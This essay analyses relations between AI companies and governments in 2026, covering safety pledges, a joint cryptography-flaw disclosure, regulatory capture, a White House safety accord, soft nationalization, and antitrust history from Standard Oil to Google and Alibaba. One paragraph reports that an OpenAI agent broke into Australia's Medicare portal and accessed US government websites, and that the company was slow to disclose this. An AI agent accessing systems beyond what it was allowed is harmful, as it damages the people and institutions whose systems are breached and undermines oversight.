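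Anthropic took some steps alone, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the shorter promise gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company will accept while its rivals aren't legally required to wait.

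A general call for regulation also commits a company to little until legislators write the details. When Massachusetts legislators did so, Axios reports, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. A federal bill may soon provide a harder test by forcing each company to say which of its principles it would accept as law.

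### The cryptography disclosure

The best evidence for continued cooperation is how two companies handled a security discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed for as long as the cryptography had been in use. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

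Federal agencies had already issued warnings on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The public could not tell from the two statements how worried to be, but officials had been able to act before an announcement alerted any attacker to the flaws. No testing arrangement could guarantee such a warning, because a government tester would have to think of asking the model the same question.

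Sharing this discovery was unusually easy for the companies, however. The flaws were not their fault, reporting them delayed no product, and the companies relied on the same cryptography themselves. They had much less to gain from reporting their own failures. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts how an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

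The two episodes suggest that mutual dependence makes companies share some kinds of information more reliably than others. A government can probably count on a company to warn it of a danger they both face, but it has less reason to expect prompt news of a failure that could bring the company a lawsuit or a delay.

US allies are even less secure. The US government is the only one that Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting the flaws to, although every country uses the internet's cryptography. Unless the companies also told other governments privately, those governments depended on the US to pass on the warning.

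### Who needs whom more

One side can also use the other's dependence to pressure it. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that when two sides need each other unequally, the one that would lose less from a break has power over the other. Conflict is therefore possible even when both sides would lose from a break. A government that expects to lose less may threaten one to get its way, and the company may refuse because it doubts the government will follow through.

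As long as several AI companies offer models of similar quality, the federal government can do without any one of them, while each American company has only one federal government to deal with. Officials can therefore punish a single company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, more easily than they can fight the whole industry. A company that pulled far ahead of the rest, as in Cotra's scenario, could gain the advantage over the government.

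The companies also do not all need the same things. Amodei wants strict controls on chips for China, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them, has opposed such controls all year, according to Parekh. A government that satisfies one will disappoint the other. Mutual dependence makes a complete and lasting break between the state and the AI industry unlikely, but it protects an individual company much less.

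### Regulatory capture

The cryptography disclosure would not reassure critics of close ties. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Such an arrangement may work well for the companies and officials involved but leave everyone else unable to judge it.

The classic account of how this goes wrong is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries more often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the usual assumption that governments regulated them to protect the public. A state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Each firm gains a great deal from a favourable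 rule, while each member of the public loses so little that it is hardly worth finding out about. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by his account had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

Sacks accuses the large AI companies of attempting something similar. He called the plan "regulatory capture" after Amodei's November essay because its costs were largely fixed. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, one of his objections is that a proposed safety rule would reach many smaller developers, because it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

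Suppose complying costs $5 million a year (a made-up figure). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 40 minutes. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it. The start-up might give up or sell itself to a larger company, even if its models were harmless.

The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios notes that companies that keep their weights private stand to gain if regulators examine open models more closely. Amodei argues that once people have copies of an open model, its developer cannot update the safeguards or withdraw it. OpenAI, which has released an open model, told Axios that Chinese progress showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but was not an argument against openness. Safety advocates add, according to VandeHei and Allen,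 that people can customise a small downloadable model in ways that remove most of its safeguards. A rule that exempted all small models to protect competition could therefore miss some dangerous ones.

Amodei has also tried to answer accusations of capture directly, acknowledging in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had prompted them. In the later essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he asked that a federal law let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying it not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and a shield from liability. This argument is fair but not decisive, because a large company can also cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one can.

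The proposed waiting period is harder to classify. It would slow the leading developers most in the short run, because they have the most capable models to use in their research. But Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If every developer waits equally long, the leader may keep its lead. Legislators could answer much of Sacks's objection by setting the threshold closer to the level of the leading models, though they would have to lower it as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

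Sacks's preferred alternative has a capture problem too. An industry can benefit from having no rules as well as from rules that suit it, and some AI industry leaders helped to delay and shorten the government's review of new models. The result may be the same either way for a government that wants information, since a captured office could receive every test result on time and still do nothing with it.

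Capture does not easily explain the government's harshest measures of 2026. A state that served the AI industry would be unlikely to have blacklisted Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies, or forced two of its models off the market. Stigler did allow for regulation that helps some firms against others. He found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks posed a greater competitive threat to railways. But to explain Anthropic's treatment this way, a critic would have to show that its rivals brought it about.

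### The "morally binding" pact

The pact that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is the clearest case of the closeness that critics fear. Its title was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and President Trump signed it alongside the executives. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

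- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others

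The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These commitments are a sensible outline of how a careful company might run itself, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to.

The pact does not require the companies to tell the government anything, and Görgen points out that no public authority can punish a breach. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise, and said he would consult the industry and soon name someone to oversee the agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be.

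The companies benefited on the same day, when Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth and predicted that data centres would become very popular. The executives agreed to do more for local schools or energy costs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen concludes that self-regulation had gone from being the companies' own bet to being state policy. He also describes a private standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch by early 2027 to help decide how companies report incidents. Altman reportedly told staff that the companies would have to create it without the government.

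The pact could still matter more than its critics think. It leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law, which would be easier for a legislature once companies had built the teams and hired the auditors. Audits also produce documents that a court or a congressional committee might later demand. American consumer law could help make the promises enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken promises about privacy as a deceptive practice. But each of these routes needs an official willing to use it, and a government on friendly terms with the companies may not have one.

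### Soft nationalization

Closeness can also give the state too much power. In soft nationalization, the state gains control over private companies through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership. As a mild measure, officials could routinely work inside AI companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants. A government could go further by requiring approval for large training runs, deciding which customers may use a model, claiming priority on computing power during a crisis, or putting its own people on a company's board. A much stronger measure is to take charge of a company, as the US government did in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It replaced their chief executives, though their shares continued to trade.

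The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move along this path in stages. The government would first ask companies for more information, through model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then require permission for some activities, such as releasing a model's weights or offering certain cyber abilities. After that, it would draw companies into its own operations with classified development work, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. It would seriously consider taking ownership only if all this failed, or after a crisis.

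The article gives practical reasons for the government to stop short of owning AI companies. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, antitrust, intellectual property and the constitution. AI companies also have ties to cloud providers, energy suppliers and millions of customers, and the state could not easily take over these ties along with the companies. A regime like the one for defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis, would give officials most of what they want with less difficulty.

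According to the article, four kinds of event could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, growing military dependence on AI, a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and a loss of visibility, in which officials learn about an important advance too late or cannot evaluate it themselves. A company that shares less to protect its independence may therefore give officials a reason to take some of that independence away.

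The theory does not easily explain why the United States dropped a legal requirement in one of the areas where requirements were expected to accumulate. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, which The Cairo Review treats as an early step toward control. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 made early access voluntary. Soft nationalization is also a very broad concept. If it includes reporting rules and safety tests, it also covers American banks and drug companies, and the term no longer distinguishes control from ordinary regulation. It is most useful for the later stages, when officials decide what a company may build and whom it may serve.

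State control would not end the conflict, and could make it worse. A company that sells to the public and rarely deals with the military has little reason to clash with it. Anthropic had already put its models into classified systems when it clashed with the Pentagon over its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The military would not have objected so strongly to those limits if it had not wanted to use the models.

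Older defence suppliers have had similar fights. In January 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy. The companies sued, arguing among other things that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2011, and the two sides settled only in 2014. Throughout, General Dynamics and Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, remained among the Pentagon's largest suppliers. Neither side could easily do without the other, so they cooperated on some projects while fighting over another.

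Officials who control a company's decisions may also fail to learn what its engineers know. They can order the company to hand over a model but cannot easily tell whether the engineers have explained all their concerns. Some engineers may resign if they dislike the state's plans. The Cairo Review describes the same problem in China, where the government has much more power over private firms but still needs their researchers to be willing and inventive.

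### Where the three views part

Some people expect the companies' growth to cause conflict with governments, some expect mutual dependence to sustain cooperation, and some worry that companies and governments will become too close. They can agree on most of what happened in 2026, but they disagree on three questions about what it means.

| Question | Growth brings conflict | Dependence keeps the peace | Closeness is the danger |
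|---|---|---|---|
| Does size cause conflict? | Yes. A larger company has more to lose and more means to resist, and officials fear it more. | Mostly no. Growth makes each side more useful to the other, and quarrels come from particular people and policies. | Not reliably. Size may buy influence over officials, or lead them to take control. |
| Does conflict reduce sharing? | Yes. A company withholds what officials could use against it. | Only a little. Both sides still need the most important exchanges. | Perhaps, but a friendly or controlled relationship can also hide information from the public. |
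| Can law or public capacity replace goodwill? | They must, and governments should build them before relations worsen. | They can support goodwill, but harsh rules might damage it. | Only if the companies do not write the law and the state has experts of its own. |

The answers may differ. Growth might cause more lawsuits without reducing the sharing of test results, and governments could then tolerate a good deal of hostility. Sharing might also decline for reasons that have little to do with company size, such as a leak or one official's grudge, and breaking up large companies would then not restore it.

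Public capacity means a state's own staff, computing power and ability to test models. It matters even under a strong law, because a company can obey an order to disclose and still leave out the most important result. Officials can notice the omission only if they know enough about the models to expect such a result.

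## Does size bring conflict? The record from Standard Oil to Google and Alibaba

Growth by itself does not make companies and governments adversaries, though many of the largest technology and infrastructure firms of the past did end up fighting the state. The US government sued Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta as monopolists, and the Chinese government turned on Alibaba when it was one of the country's two most valuable companies. But other companies of similar size never had such a fight, and AT&T was on good terms with Washington for most of the time it controlled the American telephone network.

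### Standard Oil and AT&T

By about 1880 Standard Oil refined some 90 percent of American oil. John D. Rockefeller's company was efficient, but it also extracted secret discounts from the railways, which carried its competitors' oil as well. Small producers and refiners complained for decades without much effect. An Ohio court ordered Standard's trust to dissolve in 1892, and the company reorganised in New Jersey. The complaints reached a national audience in 1902, when the journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been one of the small oilmen, began publishing a history of the company in a popular magazine. In 1906 a new federal office, the Bureau of Corporations, documented the secret railway rates, and the government sued that November. Standard Oil fought the case to the Supreme Court, lost in May 1911 and was split into 34 companies. Its share of refining had already fallen to about 64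 percent, because new oil fields had brought in competitors. Rockefeller kept his shares in the new companies and became much richer.

President Theodore Roosevelt sued Standard Oil, which had lobbied against the creation of the Bureau of Corporations, but did not sue US Steel, an even larger company that made about two-thirds of American steel. In 1905 US Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, had agreed to open the company's books to the bureau, and expected in return a chance to correct any violations privately. Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, did not feel bound by this understanding. His administration sued US Steel in October 1911, partly over a purchase that Roosevelt had personally allowed, and the company did not win the case until 1920. Of all the historical cases, this one most resembles the voluntary agreements between AI companies and CAISI, because US Steel gave information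 in exchange for goodwill.

AT&T also chose to settle. In the years before 1913 it bought up competing telephone companies and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. The independents complained, the Justice Department sued, and some officials wanted the Post Office to take over the telephones. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the attorney general offering that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competitors without official approval, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. The government accepted the offer, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Over the following decades AT&T became a monopoly with regulated prices, an arrangement it mostly liked.

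The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1949, this time to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. Western Electric also built radars and missiles for the armed forces, and later that year it took over managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Department pressed the Justice Department to be lenient, arguing that a separation would harm national security. The resulting 1956 decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but required the company to license its patents and stay out of most businesses other than telephones. A House subcommittee later criticised the terms as far too soft.

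When the government sued AT&T for a third time, in 1974, the company was no more dominant than it had been in 1956, but it now had rivals with a right to use its network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission had allowed customers to attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's lines, and in 1969 it allowed a small company, MCI, to sell a long-distance service. AT&T made it difficult for rivals to connect, and in 1973 its chairman, John deButts, told a meeting of state regulators that he opposed the new competition. MCI sued in March 1974, and the Justice Department sued in November.

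In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop the case, giving much the same reasons that had worked in the 1950s. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the breakup took effect at the start of 1984. The military usefulness that had protected the company under an earlier administration did not protect it under this one. AT&T continued to run Sandia throughout the lawsuit and for nine years after the breakup.

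### IBM and Microsoft

IBM had about 70 percent of the market for large computers when the Justice Department sued it on 17 January 1969, the last working day of the Johnson administration. Smaller manufacturers had accused it of using its size to keep them out, and one of them, Control Data, had filed its own suit a month earlier. IBM contested everything, and the trial did not begin until 1975 and took around 700 days in court. Baxter dropped the case as "without merit" on 8 January 1982, the same day he announced the AT&T settlement. By then minicomputers and personal computers had made large computers less important. During the case, IBM had also begun to sell software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies room to grow. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

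Microsoft was one of those companies. By 1998 it supplied the operating system for more than 90 percent of personal computers, and Netscape, which made a competing web browser, complained that Microsoft was using this position to destroy it. The Justice Department and 20 states sued that May. Bill Gates, then chief executive, argued over the meaning of ordinary words in a recorded deposition, and the judge came to distrust the company. He ordered it split in two in June 2000. A year later an appeals court cancelled the split, partly because the judge had talked to reporters about the case, but it upheld his finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The new Bush administration settled in November 2001. Microsoft agreed to give competitors technical information about Windows and to let three outside experts work inside the company with access to its source code. Their task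 resembled that of the embedded evaluators Amodei recently proposed, but they looked for breaches of a competition order rather than dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft's later history fits poorly with the theory that size causes conflict. By 2024 the company was worth about ten times as much as in 1998, but its relations with Washington were far better. It had built up a lobbying office and become one of the government's main software suppliers. When a House committee investigated the market power of technology platforms in 2019 and 2020, it examined Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, but not Microsoft. Microsoft still had some disputes with the government, which tried and failed to stop it from buying the games company Activision, but none put it at risk of being broken up.

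### Google and Meta

The government's two cases against Google had support from both parties. The Justice Department filed one over internet search under Trump in October 2020 and one over advertising technology under Biden in January 2023. According to Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, the judges found that Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their devices, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2022. Google had also forced news sites and other publishers that wanted to use its advertising exchange to use its tool for selling advertising space. Vaheesan's institute filed briefs supporting the government, but both judges clearly found that Google had broken the law. In the search case, according to the Department of Justice (2025), a nine-week trial led to a 277-page opinion in August 2024 that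 called Google "a monopolist". The advertising judgment followed in April 2025.

The government then failed to get the penalties it wanted. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, though The Hill reports that he ordered it to share some search data with competitors. A year later Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up the advertising business. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" and instead ordered Google to make its tools work with competitors' products, give publishers more data about advertising auctions, and appoint an internal monitor. AI affected both decisions. Mehta thought it was already weakening Google's hold on search, and Brinkema thought it might transform the advertising industry before a breakup was complete.

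Investors seem to have concluded that Google won. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth $4.11 trillion on the day of Brinkema's decision, and that its share price had risen 45 percent since Mehta's ruling. The advertising tools at issue bring in about 8 percent of Alphabet's revenue, so even a forced sale would have left most of the company intact.

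Google has resisted the government stubbornly, but through lobbying and the courts. ABA Journal reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and others lobbied the second Trump administration for lighter regulation, but the litigation continued. In July 2026 the enforcers asked an appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), and Google asked the same court to overturn the finding against it. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also accused the government of demanding measures that Judge Mehta never intended his order to require. The two sides have still cooperated on procedure, jointly asking for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search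 Appeal*.

Google DeepMind signed its testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, while the Justice Department was trying to break up its parent company's advertising business. The agreement suggests that a company in litigation with one part of a government may keep sharing information with other parts, although outsiders cannot tell how much DeepMind has provided.

Meta did better in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg tried to improve his relations with Trump, but the case still went to trial in the spring of 2025. The judge ruled for Meta that November, mainly because people now divide their time between its apps and competitors such as TikTok and YouTube. Meta repeats this argument on appeal, saying that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent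 on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October the FTC asked the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) describes its argument).

Federal enforcers have tried three times to break up a large technology company in this generation of cases and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. The government has been willing to sue the largest companies, but American courts have made it hard for a lawsuit to seriously damage them.

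### Europe's fines and Washington's retaliation

European regulators have moved faster than American courts, though their fines are small for companies of this size. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel and travel results and had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The fine is less than one day's revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent, which took in $403 billion in 2025. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts the Commission's competition fines against Google at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, about 3 percent of Alphabet's revenue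 in 2025 alone.

The orders that accompany the fines could matter more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover. A week earlier, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), officials had also told it to give competing AI services equal access to the features of Android devices and to share search data with other search engines. Google responded angrily in public, with its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, blaming the fine on "a small group of self-serving complainants". It was more accommodating in private. The Commission describes a constructive dialogue and says that Google had already begun to test changes.

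The fine led to a confrontation between governments. Trump announced the next day that the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). It would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries that treat American commerce unfairly. Trump had made the same threat in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion over advertising (The Washington Times, 2025). When the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million that December, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that Europe was neglecting the fair treatment it had promised in its trade agreement with the United States (Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025)).

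Washington has also threatened European companies that had nothing to do with the fines. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that Greer's office named several that might face fees or restrictions, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer. In October 2026 the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless Brussels enforced the DMA more gently, according to a POLITICO report quoted in Penfrat (2026). The two governments had opened talks about the law in April. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, presented a trade investigation as a fallback if the talks failed, but Trump announced one about six weeks later.

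In a single week of July 2026, the US president defended Google against a European competition ruling and his own Justice Department asked a court to treat the company more harshly. A company in conflict with its home government can still count on that government's help abroad. A foreign regulator has to consider how much trade it is willing to risk, and the amount at risk may be large if the company can persuade Washington to take its side.

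### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The Chinese cases moved much faster because officials did not need to persuade a court. In October 2020 Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale until then. Its payment app, Alipay, had around a billion users. Ant also arranged loans for about 500 million people, with banks supplying nearly all of the money and bearing nearly all of the risk of default. On 24 October Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai in which he accused China's banks of behaving like pawnshops and its regulators of stifling innovation. Officials summoned him on 2 November, published stricter draft rules for online lending the same day, and halted the share sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start.

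In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to choose between its site and competing ones. Alibaba did not appeal. It thanked the government for its guidance and later promised 100 billion yuan for social causes that President Xi Jinping favoured. Its market value fell by about four-fifths in the two years after its peak in October 2020, though a weak economy and fears about Chinese shares listed in New York also contributed. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, gave up control of its financial affiliate, Ant, which restructured under the central bank's supervision and paid a fine in 2023.

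The ride-hailing company Didi had a similar experience. It sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese officials had reportedly suggested that it wait until they had checked the security of its data. Within days they opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

Ma's speech probably determined when regulators acted, since they had let the share sale get to within days of completion, but it did not cause everything that followed. The stricter lending rules must have taken longer than nine days to write, and merchants had complained about Alibaba's exclusive contracts for years. Officials eased the campaign once growth had slowed and private companies had become reluctant to invest, as Lindblom would have expected. In February 2025 Xi received Ma and other business leaders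 in Beijing. By then Alibaba was one of China's main developers of AI models, which made it useful to the state in a new way.

### Large companies that stayed on good terms

Large defence contractors are the most obvious counterexample. Lockheed Martin, the largest, makes about three-quarters of its sales to the US government and needs its permission to sell most of its weapons to anyone else. The government has helped such companies grow. In 1993 Pentagon leaders warned the heads of the main contractors that shrinking budgets could not support them all, and then encouraged them to merge. Fifty-one major aerospace and defence contractors eventually became five. When officials decided the mergers had gone far enough, the industry accepted the decision. The Justice Department sued in 1998 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed gave up within four months.

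Contractors sometimes sue the government, as in the long dispute over the A-12 aircraft, and they routinely protest when a competitor wins a contract. They rarely attack a defence secretary in public or refuse to supply a product. But even a contractor on excellent terms with the government can withhold information that officials badly want. The Pentagon never bought the rights to much of the technical data for the F-35 fighter, and Lockheed has kept control of that data, so the armed forces still depend on the company for many repairs.

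A company can also be very large without controlling anything that competitors need. Walmart has had the highest revenue of any American company for most of this century. It has faced federal cases over bribery abroad and opioid prescriptions, but no administration has tried to break it up. In 1999 the FTC allowed Exxon and Mobil, the two largest descendants of Standard Oil, to merge into a company far bigger than the one the Supreme Court had dissolved. They had to sell 2,431 petrol stations to protect local competition. Unlike Standard Oil at its peak, the merged company still had many large competitors at home and abroad.

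### What separates the two groups

Four features seem to matter more than size alone: control of a channel that other businesses depend on, rivals with somewhere to take their complaints, independence from government revenue, and public challenges to officials. The entries in the table are judgments, and another reader might change a few.

| Company and period | Others depended on its channel | Rivals could complain effectively | Lived mainly on private revenue | Challenged officials publicly | Outcome |
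|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, to 1911 | Yes | Yes, in time | Yes | Rarely | Breakup |
| AT&T, 1914 to 1967 | Yes | Seldom | Yes, at regulated prices | Rarely | Cooperation and one mild settlement |
| AT&T, 1968 to 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at regulated prices | Yes | Breakup |
| IBM, 1969 to 1982 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Government dropped the case |
| Microsoft, 1998 to 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules on conduct |
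| Google, since 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rules on conduct, with appeals pending |
| Meta, since 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Meta won, with an appeal pending |
| Ant and Alibaba, 2020 to 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Halted share sale, fine, restructuring |
| Large defence contractors | No | Yes, through protests over contracts | No | Rarely | Cooperation with occasional lawsuits |

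Complaints from rivals are the best-supported explanation for conflict, because AT&T's history allows a comparison within one company. AT&T controlled the network and earned its income from customers' bills throughout, but once regulators let competitors in, there were companies with lawyers, evidence and a reason to complain to the federal government. Such complaints preceded every American case in the table except perhaps Meta's, where the FTC relied largely on the company's own emails about buying potential competitors. Rivals' complaints also matter because officials seldom know enough about an industry to recognise an abuse without help.

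A company that controls a channel its rivals need also gives them something to complain about. Businesses that can buy from someone else usually do, but a publisher that needed Google's advertising exchange, or a telephone company that needed AT&T's long-distance lines, had to ask the government for help.

The effect of earning revenue from the government is harder to judge. Contractors may avoid quarrels because they depend on one customer. They may also have fewer quarrels because contracts settle in advance what each side owes the other, and because government auditors already work in their factories. If the contracts and auditors are the reason, a company with mostly private customers could have them too. Public challenges seem to affect how fast and how harshly a government acts, but not whether it acts. Google has mostly been polite to American officials, who sued it anyway. In China,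 where officials had fewer legal limits, a single speech brought a much harsher response.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

This comparison leaves out most of the relevant history. People write books about Standard Oil and Microsoft because they fought the government, while a company that quietly changed a product after a call from an official gets little attention. Cases chosen because a conflict occurred can't show how often conflict occurs, and they make it look more likely than it is. The record can also understate conflict, because some hostility leaves no public trace and the companies involved may look cooperative.

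One way to reduce selection bias is to start with a list of large companies and then look for conflicts. At the end of 1998 the most valuable American companies included Microsoft, General Electric, Intel, Walmart, Exxon, Merck, Coca-Cola and Pfizer. Federal enforcers brought monopoly cases against two of the eight, Microsoft and Intel, which both made components that computer manufacturers could not easily replace. In 2020 the five most valuable were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook, and by March 2024 enforcers had brought monopoly cases against all but Microsoft. The rate may have risen because governments have become less tolerant of size, or because these five companies, unlike General Electric and Coca-Cola, run app stores, marketplaces, search engines and other channels that businesses use to reach customers. Twelve companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

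Size and market power tend to grow together, so it is hard to measure their separate effects. The examples of Walmart and Exxon Mobil suggest that size without control of a market leads to less conflict with governments, but these companies differ from Google in many other ways. The cases are also not independent. Baxter ended the cases against AT&T and IBM on the same day, and the judges in the Google cases relied on the appeals court's reasoning in the Microsoft case.

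Most of these disputes were about competition. The US government wanted Standard Oil to stop crushing small refiners, and it did not need Rockefeller to warn it about a new danger. An AI company holds information that officials want for its own sake, and no earlier case closely matches this. Disputes over user data and encryption come closer, because the government was asking a company for access.

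### What this suggests for AI companies

AI companies share most features of the companies that clashed with the state. Most of their revenue comes from private customers. The Pentagon's mid-2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each. At its recent rate, Anthropic earns that much from all its customers in about 26 hours. Some AI company leaders also criticise officials in public. Anthropic's disputes with the administration are the clearest example, and they matter much more to its reputation than to its sales.

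Smaller developers and their investors also accuse the leading AI companies of writing rules to suit themselves, and businesses that build products on a frontier model may find that its developer has become a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Independent telephone companies faced a similar problem with AT&T in 1912, but Windsurf could turn to other models. As long as several companies offer models of similar quality, none of them controls a channel the way AT&T did. If one company pulled well ahead, this protection would disappear just as officials were becoming more afraid of that company.

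Like defence contractors, leading AI companies have a growing role in classified work and depend on government permission, in their case for exports, chips and power. AT&T's history suggests that such ties may win a company considerable patience from the government, but are unlikely to do so reliably. The Defense Department persuaded the Justice Department to treat AT&T leniently in the 1950s but failed to in 1981.

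On this evidence, more lawsuits between AI companies and the US government are likely as the companies grow, especially if one of them takes a clear lead. Lawsuits alone would probably not end cooperation. AT&T ran a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government while the government was breaking it up, and Google DeepMind agreed to government testing during its parent's trials. American courts are also slow. The monopoly cases against Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft took between three and a half and thirteen years, and the one over Google's search business has lasted more than six. Developers replace their leading models in months, so a court order about a particular model would usually arrive after people had stopped using it.

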